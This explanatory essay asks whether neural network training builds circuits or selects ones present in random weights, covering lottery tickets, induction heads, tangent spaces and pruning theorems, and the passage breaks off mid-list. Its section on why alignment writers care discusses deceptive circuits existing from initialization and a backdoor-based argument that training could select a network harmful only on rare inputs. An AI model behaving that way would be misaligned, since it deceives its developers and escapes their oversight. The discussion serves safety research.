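# Do neural networks build circuits during training or uncover ones already there? Evidence from studies of circuit formation

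## What it would mean for a circuit to exist before training

A circuit is a set of weights or components in a neural network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as detecting an edge in a picture or repeating a name from earlier in a text. Researchers disagree about how much training contributes to forming circuits. Many think that training builds them more or less from nothing. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes AI models, describes large models as starting out unorganised and gaining structure as training proceeds. Others suspect that a large network already contains many accidental circuits in its random starting weights, and that training mostly selects the useful ones and strengthens them. This idea grew out of the lottery ticket hypothesis, a 2018 proposal about small trainable parts of networks, but goes considerably further.

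### Weights, training and two example circuits

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a simple network, the first layer of units, or neurons, receives an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each neuron multiplies every value it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on up to the final answer. Before training starts, the computer draws the weights at random, and these starting values are called the network's initialization.

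Training changes the weights by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. The training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The gradient is local, so it does not show that changing a weight would lower the loss if the reduction depends on another weight changing first. This makes it harder to explain how a circuit with several parts could begin to form.

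The induction circuit is a well-studied case. Language models use it to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the same text. Most of these models are transformers, networks that take in a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Their characteristic component is the attention head, which copies information from some positions in the text to others. Take the sequence "red cup blue jug red". A model with an induction circuit predicts "cup", and it needs two heads to do so:

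1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "cup" now carries a trace of "red", the position of "blue" a trace of "cup", and so on.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final "red" searches for a position that carries a trace of "red". It finds "cup" and raises the probability of "cup" as the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the circuit as such a pair of heads in different layers. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), a single layer would not be enough because, before any copying, the first "cup" and the last "red" share no information that a head could match. The pair is enough in a small model that consists only of two attention layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains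 that larger models use a more complicated mechanism based on the same principle.

Neither head lowers the loss without the other, yet something in the gradient must have favoured each head before its partner existed. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a survey for readers in AI alignment, takes this puzzle from a discussion by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Much of the appeal of the "already there" idea is that the puzzle would mostly go away if the random starting weights happened to contain a rough version of one of the heads.

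The other standard example is modular addition, in which a network receives two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, so 9 + 5 gives 2. Researchers train a small network on some of the p² possible pairs and test it on the rest. The network may memorize its training pairs early but answer the other pairs at about chance level until much later in training. This delayed generalization is called grokking. As with the induction circuit, the part of the network that generalizes might have been there at the start, or might have developed during the long period when test accuracy stayed near chance.

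### What Frankle and Carbin proposed, and what others made of it

Engineers had known for decades that they could delete, or prune, most of a trained network's weights without hurting its accuracy, but the sparse networks that remained were hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018) reported an exception in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They hypothesized that a dense network with random starting weights contains a subnetwork, which they called a winning ticket, that can be trained alone from those same starting weights to match the whole network's test accuracy in no more training steps.

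To state the hypothesis formally, let θ₀ be the network's starting weights. A mask m contains a 0 or a 1 for each weight, and multiplying the weights by the mask, written m ⊙ θ₀, sets the unwanted ones to zero. Suppose the full network, trained from θ₀, reaches its lowest loss on held-out examples at step j, with test accuracy a. The hypothesis is that some mask keeps only a small share of the weights and that training from m ⊙ θ₀ reaches its lowest held-out loss at a step j′ ≤ j, with test accuracy a′ ≥ a.

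To find such masks, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted the weights that ended up smallest, set the survivors back to their starting values, and trained again, usually over several rounds. In a network of 266,000 weights for recognizing handwritten digits, tickets with about 21 percent of the weights reached their lowest held-out loss 38 percent sooner than the full network. Then came the control that gives the hypothesis its name. They kept the mask and drew new random starting weights, and the same sparse network now took about two and a half times as long as the ticket and ended half a percentage point less accurate. So the shape of the subnetwork could not account for the result alone, and the particular starting weights mattered. (In larger networks the tickets exist only from a point early in training, as MIT CSAIL's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, the project's page, acknowledges.)

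Frankle and Carbin separately conjectured that "SGD seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights", and they described the conjecture as untested. If it is correct, large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. The conjecture is about what happens inside the full network during ordinary training, whereas the hypothesis is about what happens to a subnetwork after an experimenter has removed everything else.

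A third version circulates among alignment writers. In *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that in a random network "there is a sub-network that is already decent at the task", and that training then reinforces that sub-network and dampens the others. He admitted that his understanding was vague. John Wentworth quoted this summary approvingly in 2021 as a description of the lottery ticket hypothesis, but then argued that its strongest forms could not be right.

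The paraphrase does not follow from the hypothesis, because the definition of a winning ticket does not require any accuracy before training. A ticket for telling photographs of dogs from photographs without dogs might be right only half the time before training. If it learns in no more steps than the full network and ends up at least as accurate, it satisfies j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a, so it is a winning ticket. Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, pointed out in the comments under Kokotajlo's post that the original tickets are easy to train but do not perform well untrained. Kokotajlo then added a note to the post saying that the summary was importantly wrong or at least went importantly beyond the evidence.

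Before that concession, Kokotajlo had pointed out that Frankle and Carbin find a ticket by resetting the surviving weights of a trained network to their initial values. If the early ticket and the final circuit were different things, training would have to destroy the first and build the second in exactly the same place. Filan replied that he expected this, because training takes a long time and the ticket's weights change in response to all the other weights in the network, which are of similar size. The computation could therefore change while its location stayed the same. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an independent review of the debate, is more favorable to the paraphrase. It takes later work on untrained subnetworks as support, provided that "decent" may mean better than chance but worse than a simple linear classifier, and adds that training changes the subnetwork a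 great deal as well as reinforcing it. Those two qualifications leave little of the view that training merely strengthens a circuit that is already there.

In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) directly tested whether a winning ticket behaves the same way inside a larger network as it does alone. They accept the lottery ticket hypothesis but reject the lottery as an explanation of why large networks learn. They generated data with a small network of four hidden neurons and trained other networks of the same size to imitate it. Some runs succeeded, reaching a loss below 10⁻²⁰, and they kept the starting weights of those runs as certified winning tickets. Then they put each ticket into a network with one additional neuron, gave that neuron random weights, and trained the whole network. Only about 65 percent of these runs succeeded, whereas all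 of them should have if containing a winning ticket were enough.

Their explanation is that the ticket has to reach the solution and every other weight has to settle where it does no harm. The same experiments are evidence against the idea that each subnetwork is an independent draw. A network with eight hidden neurons contains 70 groups of four. If each group fails with probability p₀, independently of the others, the whole network should fail with probability at most p₀⁷⁰, which is practically zero. Failures became rarer as Martinelli and colleagues widened the networks, but far more slowly than independence would predict. These are tiny networks on an artificial task, so the 65 percent figure doesn't indicate how large the effect is elsewhere. The researchers also degraded tickets in a larger image classifier, but there they chose the additional weights to oppose the ticket's first training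 step.

### Four meanings of "already there"

Wentworth objected to the paraphrase because he doubted that today's networks contain dog-recognizing circuits before training. Some readers replied that experiments had found such circuits in untrained networks. Much of the disagreement came from the word "contain", which can mean at least four different things here.

A circuit is *working at initialization* if some part of the untrained network already does the computation. For instance, a neuron might respond reliably to photographs of dogs, and not to other images, before any training. Training would then only need to increase the weight that carries this neuron's output to the answer. Wentworth thinks such a neuron is extremely unlikely. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with their size that no network is big enough to include most of them by luck. A dog detector is less arbitrary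 than a random circuit, but he does not think this makes it likely enough to appear by chance. He makes an exception for very small circuits, since some random neurons may well act as edge detectors from the start.

The second claim is weaker. A computation is *extractable at initialization* if it appears in the untrained network only after someone deletes weights or re-encodes the inputs and outputs. For example, a dog detector might appear once an experimenter deletes the right nine tenths of the network. Theorems and experiments support claims like this, often called the "strong" lottery ticket hypothesis. Wentworth replies that deleting weights changes what the remaining neurons compute, so searching for the right deletions is itself a form of training. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* adds that each neuron's output mixes the contributions of all the subnetworks that include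 it, generally an exponential number, so a good subnetwork can exist even if no neuron outputs its result.

Even if a dog detector can be extracted from a network by deletion, ordinary training may not find it. Suppose the network's answer is a weighted sum of the neurons in its last hidden layer, h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on, with output weights v₁, v₂ and so on. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for vₖ is proportional to the average of (answer − label) × hₖ(x) over the photographs. If hₖ is unrelated to the network's current errors about dogs, this average is close to zero and gradient descent barely changes vₖ. A subnetwork that detects dogs perfectly after the deletions may have no neuron related to those errors while the rest of the network is in place.

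An intermediate claim is that the untrained network has a *partial signal at initialization*, meaning weak, incomplete ingredients of the computation that training can strengthen. For example, one neuron might respond slightly more to fur than to grass, and a combination of several hundred such neurons might detect dogs better than chance. Some of Wentworth's readers argued that requiring a perfectly reliable dog neuron was too strict, since gradient descent can easily find a useful linear combination of unreliable ones. For the induction circuit, *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* suggests a more specific ingredient, a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens. This head would pass along a blurred version of the information that a previous-token head supplies, which might be enough to make a later induction head slightly useful, so that the two heads begin to improve each other.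 In its loosest form, the partial-signal claim can hardly be false, because almost any random neuron will correlate a little with dogs on a finite set of photographs. It becomes informative when someone specifies the ingredient in advance, measures its strength, and shows that the final circuit grew out of it.

Wentworth's own proposal is that the dog detector lies in the *parameter tangent space* of the untrained network. Training looks for weights θ such that f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ for every training photograph xᵢ and its label yᵢ. If a solution lies close enough to the starting weights θ₀, one can treat the output as linear in the changes to the weights:

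f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σₖ Δθₖ · ∂f/∂θₖ(x; θ₀)

Here Δθₖ is the change in the k-th weight. The derivative that multiplies it is a function of the photograph and measures how sensitive the network's answer to that photograph is to that weight. The random starting weights fix all these derivative functions before training begins. The tangent space is the set of functions that the right-hand side can produce as the changes Δθ vary. In Wentworth's version, a lottery ticket is any function in this set rather than a subnetwork.

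A single neuron shows how this differs from reweighting what is already there. Let f(x) = v · max(0, w · x), where w holds the neuron's input weights and v is its output weight, with initial value v₀. A small change in v rescales the neuron's existing response. A small change Δw in the input weights adds the term v₀(Δw · x) for the photographs that activate the neuron, and this term can detect a pattern that no neuron in the network detected before. A network with millions of neurons has many such terms to combine, so its tangent space can contain a dog detector even if nothing in the unchanged network detects dogs.

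Wentworth prefers this version partly because he thinks each weight in a very large network moves only a little during training, so the final weights solve the real equations and nearly solve the linear ones too. He also relies on Mingard and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that large networks approximate certain Bayesian models, and that these models account for most of the networks' success on new data. On this picture, training rules out every function in the tangent space that doesn't match the data and picks one of the rest more or less at random. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, suggested a test: solve the linear problem directly for a random network and see whether the result is as good as ordinary gradient descent's. Commenters on *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* doubted that the approximation holds for recent language models, or even for plain older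 networks.

Even where the approximation is good, being in the tangent space does little to distinguish one function from another. If a network has many more weights than training photographs, then for any labeling of those photographs, even a random one, its tangent space will usually contain a function that fits. The tangent space contains the dog detector, but also a function that mislabels every dog in the training set. Wentworth's more substantive claim is that training stays within the tangent space and selects a function from it.

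A circuit that already worked at initialization would also satisfy the other three descriptions, but they don't require that it worked then. Working at initialization is the only one of the four descriptions that fits the plain meaning of Kokotajlo's phrase.

### Why alignment writers care

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, worry that a network might learn to behave well during training for the wrong reasons. If training constructs circuits, developers may be able to steer it away from deceptive ones before they form. If training selects among circuits that already exist, deceptive ones may be candidates from the first step. A comment under *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* identifies this difference as the point that matters for safety, and cites biological evolution as an example of construction, in which anything resembling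 an agent took a very long time to appear.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, turned the worry into an argument in 2021. *parsing abram on gradations of inner alignment obstacles*, a summary of his post, traces it to backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a network behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Demski supposes that a clever enough engineer could design a training procedure that produces normal behaviour on all the ordinary training examples and harmful behaviour on some others. If training only selects among candidates already in the random network, the harmful candidate this procedure would select was there from the start. It fits the ordinary examples as well as a harmless candidate does, so nothing in those examples would lead training to discard it. The argument is a problem for any safety plan that assumes a network starts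 free of deception and aims only to keep it that way. Demski first devised it as an objection to this form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure that it was.

Kokotajlo offered two replies. Harmful candidates might be present but so outnumbered by benign ones that the network as a whole behaves well. Or the engineer's special procedure might *make* a candidate harmful, much as brainwashing an ordinary person into a killer wouldn't show that the person had been one before. Demski agreed that the brainwashing reply would relieve the worry under the original hypothesis, where a ticket is merely something trainable, but he thought it worked less well for the tangent-space version, where the tickets are the finished functions. Kokotajlo also came to see that version as the alarming one. He argued that if training picks at random among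 all the functions that fit, and more of those are deceptive than aligned, we should expect deception, but he did not show that deceptive functions are more numerous.

Another commenter objected that in this sense a rock "contains" deceptive agents, since one could find almost any computation in it given enough freedom in how to read its physical states. The objection is fair against claims of containment alone, especially for anything that appears only after deletion or re-encoding. It is weaker against the tangent-space worry, because the danger Demski and Kokotajlo describe depends on which function training selects, and a rock is not trained.

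## What each explanation predicts about a training run

In 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum tried to explain how an induction circuit starts to form when neither of its heads seems useful without the other. Language models form the circuit in a phase change, a short stretch of training in which a capability improves abruptly after a plateau. Nanda and Lieberum considered three explanations, which they restated with three colleagues in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

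### Three ways to start a circuit

One explanation, which borrows from the lottery ticket hypothesis, is that a random network contains many partial circuits that interfere with each other a good deal, and its output is roughly their average. Most of these circuits are useless, so the gradients that would strengthen them change direction from batch to batch and average out to zero. A few are slightly useful. Their gradients are just as noisy but have a small average in a consistent direction, so SGD strengthens them over many steps.

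Nanda's suggested seed is a head that attends evenly to all tokens so far and leaves their average at each position. In "red cup blue jug red", the first "red" makes up half of the average at "cup", a third at "blue" and a quarter at "jug". A later head that attends to traces of "red" would therefore slightly favour "cup", which is the right answer. A network hardly needs luck to start with such a seed, though, because small starting weights make a head's attention scores nearly equal, so almost every untrained head attends almost evenly. Luck could still affect how clearly the head passes on the average and whether any later head responds to it.

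*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* points out that the lottery explanation also depends on Frankle and Carbin's further conjecture about SGD, not just on the lottery ticket hypothesis. The paper adds that the conjecture could explain induction circuits, but that this is not evidence that it is true, because other explanations are possible.

Under the random-walk explanation, the weights drift until rough versions of both heads happen to exist at the same time, and the gradient then completes them. Nanda and his colleagues thought this was not enough on its own, because induction circuits occupy a very small region of the space of possible weights. The evolutionary explanation is that one head may be useful before the other exists, just as a light-sensitive membrane is useful to an animal before its eye has a lens. A previous-token head could well be useful alone in ordinary text, because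 knowing whether "New" came before "York" helps predict the next word.

### The experiment with random tokens

Nanda and Lieberum tested the evolutionary explanation by removing this kind of help. They generated sequences of random tokens, copied a stretch of each sequence to a later place in it, and trained a transformer with two attention layers to predict the copied tokens. In one example, 7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8 3 1 9 9 2 5, the stretch "8 3 1 9" occurs twice. Apart from the copying, the tokens are independent, so the previous token carries no information about the next one. A previous-token head therefore can't lower the loss unless something like an induction head is already using its output. The model learned the task anyway, in a sharp phase change, even though it saw new sequences at every step and had nothing to memorize. They concluded that the evolutionary explanation was incomplete.

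A reader called this reasoning intuitively sound but not quite bulletproof, since the model might have some other incentive to develop one of the heads. There is a plausible one for the induction head. Every token the model has to predict has already occurred in the sequence, so a head that attends evenly to earlier tokens and makes them all more likely would lower the loss even without a previous-token head. An induction head has to both search and copy, and it could start out only copying. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) describes a similar progression in an experiment by Edelman and colleagues (2024). Models in that experiment first treated all symbols as equally likely, then based their predictions on how often each had occurred in the current sequence, and only later on which symbol tended to follow which.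 The random-token experiment therefore rules out an independent use for the previous-token head, but not for the copying part of the induction head.

Nanda also admitted in a footnote that he had not verified that the model formed an induction circuit. He argued that the model must combine attention heads somehow, because a single head can't pick out a position by what its neighbour contains. The 2023 paper makes the same argument without the caveat and says the model forms an induction circuit.

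Later work gives some reason to do this check. Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer models on artificial text in which they controlled how often the first token of an earlier pair reappeared and how often the same token then followed it. When the tokens were otherwise independent, no induction heads formed, even with both rates at 0.9. They tested for induction heads by checking whether any head attended to the right position in repeated random text, and other measures did show partial induction-like behaviour. Their task also differed from that of Nanda and Lieberum, who repeated a whole stretch of tokens and trained the model only on the copied ones. The results don't contradict each other, but repetition among random tokens evidently doesn't guarantee an induction circuit.

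Induction heads did form reliably when Aoyama and colleagues combined frequent, reliable repetition with a dependence between neighbouring tokens. This result does not clearly support the evolutionary explanation, because apart from the repeats, the odds of the next token in their data depended only on the current one. A previous-token head would still not have improved predictions by itself.

### A circuit made of two numbers

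Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that the lottery and random-walk explanations were different. He pointed out that in both, the gradients accelerate once weak versions of all the components are in place. Nanda agreed that the two were hard to tell apart, since a winning ticket present at the start looks much like one that forms by chance in the first 200 steps.

Let a be the strength of one part of a circuit and b the strength of the other. The circuit's output is their product, and the correct output is 1. With the loss ½(1 − ab)², gradient descent in very small steps gives

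a′ = b(1 − ab)  and  b′ = a(1 − ab),

where a′ and b′ are the rates at which a and b change. Each part grows at a rate proportional to the other, which is the induction puzzle in its barest form. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, derived and solved these equations for networks whose neurons only add and multiply. If the parts start out equal, the product u = ab follows u′ = 2u(1 − u), and from a starting value u₀ it grows as

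u(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/u₀ − 1)e^(−2t)).

The outcome depends on the starting values as follows.

| Start (a, b) | What happens to the product |
|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.01) | reaches one half at about t = 4.6 |
| (0.001, 0.001) | reaches one half at about t = 6.9 |
| (0.01, 0) | reaches one half at about t = 5.3 |
| (1, 0) | reaches one half at about t = 0.6, with no plateau |
| (0, 0) | never changes |
| (0.01, −0.01) | returns to zero as both parts shrink |

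From the first two starting points, the product stays near zero for most of the wait, then climbs from 10 to 90 percent in only about 2.2 units of time. A seed ten times smaller makes the plateau 2.3 units longer and leaves the climb unchanged. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) derives the same pattern for a simplified transformer. If the starting weights have size α, the length of the plateau is proportional to log(1/α), and the duration of the drop that follows doesn't depend on α. Saxe and colleagues also found that their formula roughly matched a simulated network with nonlinear neurons, although they expected the match to depend on the task.

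The third row helps with the original puzzle by showing that one weak part is enough. The second part can start from exactly zero because the first supplies its gradient. There is no gradient only when both are zero, and real networks can form the circuit even then. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* shows it forming from all-zero weights in a simplified transformer. The last row is a special case because the two parts have equal strength and opposite signs. If they start from (0.01, −0.009) instead, b shrinks, changes sign at about t = 1.5 and then grows along with a, and the product reaches one half at about t = 7.6. A seed with the wrong sign usually delays the circuit without preventing it.

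Noise from the choice of batches can't move this model away from (0, 0), because b multiplies every example's contribution to the gradient for a, and a does the same for b. In a larger network, the same weights also take part in other computations, and training on those could push them away from zero. If this drift brought both parts to 0.01 during the first 200 steps, they would then grow exactly as if they had started there, so the later loss curve wouldn't show which explanation was right.

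The same ambiguity affects the larger question of whether training builds circuits or uncovers them. A circuit that starts from (0.01, 0.01) has one ten-thousandth of its final strength. Anyone who inspected the network during training would see almost nothing at first, and then two parts growing together and speeding each other up. This growth would look like construction, but it also amplifies something that the starting weights contained. Evidence that a circuit assembled gradually, with a plateau followed by acceleration, is therefore consistent with the view that training strengthens a latent circuit, as long as "latent" means a partial signal at initialization.

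The plateau does count against the stronger claim that one half of the circuit already worked at full strength before training. If it had, as in the (1, 0) row, the other half would have had a strong gradient immediately, and the product would have risen fastest at the first step. A long plateau suggests that neither half was close to finished, or that one was but the other could not yet use it.

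An abrupt improvement also does not show that the parts were in different layers. A single attention head contains a product of two parts as well, since it must both attend to the right position and copy the right information from it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* reports a sharp phase change in a one-layer model trained to find and repeat the only token above 9 in a sequence.

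### Observations that would separate the explanations

The loss curve of a single run is therefore a poor test, and comparisons between runs are more informative. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) made several in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, using a task where a partial solution helps even less than it does in induction. Each input is a row of n random values, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the values at k hidden positions. A guess with all but one of the positions right predicts the label no better than chance. Many kinds of small network still learned the task, usually after a long plateau. Nanda's main argument against the random walk comes from modular addition, where he measured the circuit growing well before test accuracy rose.

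The following observations would help to discriminate between the three explanations.

1. *Repeat the run from the same starting weights with different batches.* If the seed was there at the start, the circuit should form at about the same time and in the same place. If the network stumbled on it, both should vary. Barak and colleagues found that the timing depended heavily on the starting weights and varied little between runs that shared them. This favours the lottery explanation over the random walk, but it doesn't mean that the untrained network had nearly solved the task. The chance that a random network's output correlates noticeably with the right answer shrinks exponentially as n grows. To address Nanda's worry about the first 200 steps, an experimenter could vary the batches in those steps alone and see whether the same heads still form.

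2. *Compare the waiting times of many runs.* A blind search with the same chance of success at every step is more likely to succeed at the first step than at any other particular step, so some runs should finish very early. In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw no such lucky ones. For induction heads the evidence is thinner but similar: Aoyama and colleagues repeated six training configurations with three random seeds each, and the heads appeared at nearly the same time in all three.

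3. *Change the batch size.* A larger batch averages away noise. With the learning rate unchanged, this should slow a random walk, whereas a weak but consistent gradient should become easier to follow. In the language models of Aoyama and colleagues, larger batches brought induction heads forward. According to their fitted formula, doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps before the heads appear by about 23 percent, although the model will have read about 55 percent more text by then. This result is hard to reconcile with a walk driven by batch noise, but it fits the evolutionary explanation as well as the lottery one.

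4. *Change the size of the network.* If training had to wait for a rare, nearly complete circuit, a larger network should find one much sooner, because it has more places to look. Barak and colleagues found that extra width stopped helping beyond a certain point, and model size did not significantly affect when induction heads appeared in the study by Aoyama and colleagues. Amplification of a weak seed survives this test more easily. In the two-number model a seed twice as strong saves only 0.7 units of time, so a larger network with somewhat better seeds would gain little.

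5. *Check whether one part is useful alone.* The evolutionary explanation predicts that one part appears first and lowers the loss before the other exists. Removing the second part from a half-trained network should then leave some of the benefit in place. Barak and colleagues give an example in which this route is closed. Training a deeper network one layer at a time never beat chance on their task, but training all the layers together solved it almost perfectly. At least in that network, the layers did not need separate rewards.

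6. *Identify the seed before training, then remove it.* This is the most direct test of the lottery explanation. Researchers usually track a growing circuit with a progress measure, a quantity computed from the network's internals that rises before performance does. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, they typically derive it from the finished circuit and then apply it to checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. A search guided by the finished circuit will probably find some faint resemblance in the starting weights, so the resemblance has to be stronger than in other random networks. It should also predict which heads will form the circuit. Finally, if an experimenter erases the seed and leaves the other starting weights alone, the circuit should form later or somewhere else. If it forms in the same heads at the same time, the supposed seed was not what started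 it.

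## What untrained networks can already do

The best evidence that circuits exist before training comes from networks in which most or all of the random starting weights stay fixed. Researchers have turned such networks into accurate image classifiers by deleting some of the weights, and have made random transformers do arithmetic by training only the embedding and output layers. But they used training data to choose the deletions and the token encodings, and those choices might account for much of the result.

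### Image classifiers from random weights

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, first applied masks from trained networks to the untrained weights, which raised accuracy well above chance. They then trained masks directly, leaving every weight at its random starting value and learning a probability of keeping it. At each step they drew a mask from these probabilities, measured the loss, and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent. The best masks gave 95.3 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and 65.4 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training of the same networks gave 97.7 and 75.4 percent.

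Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the probabilities with scores. In their method, edge-popup, each layer uses only the weights with the highest scores, for example the top 30 percent. For a weight w that leads from neuron u to neuron v, each step changes the score by

Δs = −α · g · z · w,

where α is the step size, z is the output of u, and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the total input of v. Ordinary gradient descent would change the weight itself by −α · g · z. The scores therefore follow the same error signal as ordinary training, multiplied by a fixed random number. The scores of deleted weights keep changing too, so a deleted weight can return.

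On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, this method found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that was 73.3 percent accurate. The subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million, although ordinary training takes the full Wide ResNet-50 to 78.1 percent. Reaching 73.3 percent required unusual starting weights, which all had the same magnitude within each layer and differed only in sign, so the result can't have come from a few weights with exceptionally lucky values. With standard, normally distributed weights, the method reached 67.95 percent.

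In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Ramanujan and colleagues got the highest accuracy when they kept between 30 and 70 percent of the untrained network's weights. As the share approached 100 percent, which leaves the network unchanged, its answers became random.

### Why deletion can produce almost any network

Ramanujan and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why good subnetworks exist. Suppose each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough. If there are S subnetworks, the chance that none is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S, and S grows so quickly with width that this chance approaches zero. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, which they are not, but later proofs avoid this assumption.

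*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that a wide enough random network with twice as many layers as a target network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that approximates the target. The proof matches each weight in the target with a single random weight close to it, which requires a very wide network. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) needed far less width because it approximated each target weight with a sum of several random weights.

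Suppose the target network has a connection of strength 0.30, and the random network has five weights: 0.62, −0.35, 0.81, −0.48 and 0.17. The closest single weight is 0.17, which misses by 0.13. But 0.62 − 0.48 + 0.17 = 0.31, which misses by 0.01. Five weights have 32 subsets and twenty have about a million, so with twenty random weights the best sum typically misses by a few millionths. Getting within ε of the target strength takes about 1/ε random weights if only one may be used, but only about log(1/ε) if any subset may be summed.

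An extra layer in the network makes the addition possible by replacing each direct connection in the target with many two-step paths. The strength of a path depends on the product of its two random weights, and the mask keeps a set of paths whose strengths add up to the weight of the direct connection. Because neurons output only positive values, the construction handles positive and negative inputs through separate groups of paths. For a target with l layers of d neurons each, the bound of Malach and colleagues requires a width of order d⁵l²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100, the factor d⁵ alone is ten billion. Pensia and colleagues reduced the required width to order d·log(dl/ε), with the probability of failure also at most ε. They proved that no pruning method can do much better for two-layer networks.

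*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to attention. A head uses two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, to compute how strongly one position attends to another from the vectors at those positions. Deleting entries from a single random matrix cannot in general approximate an arbitrary matrix, but the product of two random matrices again provides sums of many paths, so the proof needs no extra layers here. The result applies to whole transformers without normalization layers, which most real language models use to rescale activations. In a test with a single attention head, the error shrank as 0.8·e^(−0.06n), where n is the head's internal width, so it halved with roughly every 12 added dimensions.

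Otsuka and colleagues also trained masks on randomly initialized versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. When they followed the theory and made the random query and key weights about 2.8 times larger, the masked models' loss came closer to that of trained models.

### Masking as a kind of training

John Wentworth accepts that such subnetworks exist but denies that deletion merely reveals them. In the comments under *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, his 2021 post on the tangent-space version, he describes a network with many parallel connections between every pair of neurons, with weights spaced like 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Keeping the 4 and the 1 and deleting the rest gives a weight of 5 between two neurons. The right deletions can produce any circuit with that number of neurons. Yet every pair of neurons starts with identical wiring, so it seems wrong to call anything in the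 original network useful.

The proof by Pensia and colleagues uses much the same example, with random numbers in place of powers of two. They also show that, with high probability, a single random network can approximate every target of a given size, each with a different mask. Like the tangent space, the random network therefore contains both a dog detector and a network that gives the wrong answer for every dog, which differ only in their masks.

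A mask that keeps 30 percent of the 69 million weights in a Wide ResNet-50 can hold about 60 million bits of information, whereas the labels of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs amount to about 13 million. Everything in the subnetwork that is specific to photographs could therefore have come from the choice of mask. The mask doesn't simply store the labels, though, since the subnetwork also classifies new photographs.

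Zhou and colleagues concluded that "masking is training". In their reading, deleting weights works partly because it moves weights toward zero that training would have moved that way anyway. Malach and colleagues proved that finding the best mask is computationally hard in general, just as finding the best weights is. These are worst-case results, and practical methods do find good masks, but the search still takes computation. *Double-Scoring* (2026) describes a method that reliably extracts good untrained subnetworks using essentially the same amount of computation as standard training.

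A less familiar theorem by Malach and colleagues makes Wentworth's point more precise. In a network with one hidden layer, deleting a whole neuron doesn't change how the others respond, so this kind of pruning only selects from what is already there. They proved that it is about as powerful as keeping a layer of random neurons and training only the weights on their outputs. An earlier result that they cite shows that such a model can't approximate even one additional neuron unless its number of neurons or the size of its output weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Deleting individual weights can do so efficiently because it changes what the surviving neurons respond to, so most of the power of masks comes from making new neurons out of old ones.

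Wentworth's readers had two main replies. One reader cited the theorems against his claim that there are too many possible circuits for a network to include most of them. The number of subnetworks also grows enormously, the reader argued, so a modest increase in width is enough. Wentworth answered that those subnetworks work only after pruning, and the reader accepted the distinction. The other reader accepted the example of parallel connections but pointed out that real networks need random starting weights, because otherwise the gradients would be the same everywhere. In this reader's account, each connection in a random network belongs to many subcircuits, good and bad, and the gradient roughly measures how much it contributes to the good ones compared with the bad. That may be right, but it describes a partial signal rather than a finished circuit, and mask experiments don't measure how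 strong the signal is. Wentworth conceded that he might have exaggerated how wrong the simple picture was.

### A random transformer with trained embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Zhong and Andreas used a different method, without deletion. A transformer's embedding turns each token and its position into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The middle layers transform these vectors, and the unembedding turns the last vector into a prediction. They trained only the embedding and unembedding, leaving the middle layers at their random starting weights. They reasoned that if the trained model could do a task, the random layers must already perform it on inputs encoded the right way.

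They tried four tasks with two-layer models:

- *Modular addition* with p = 199, with 95 percent of the pairs for training and the rest for testing.
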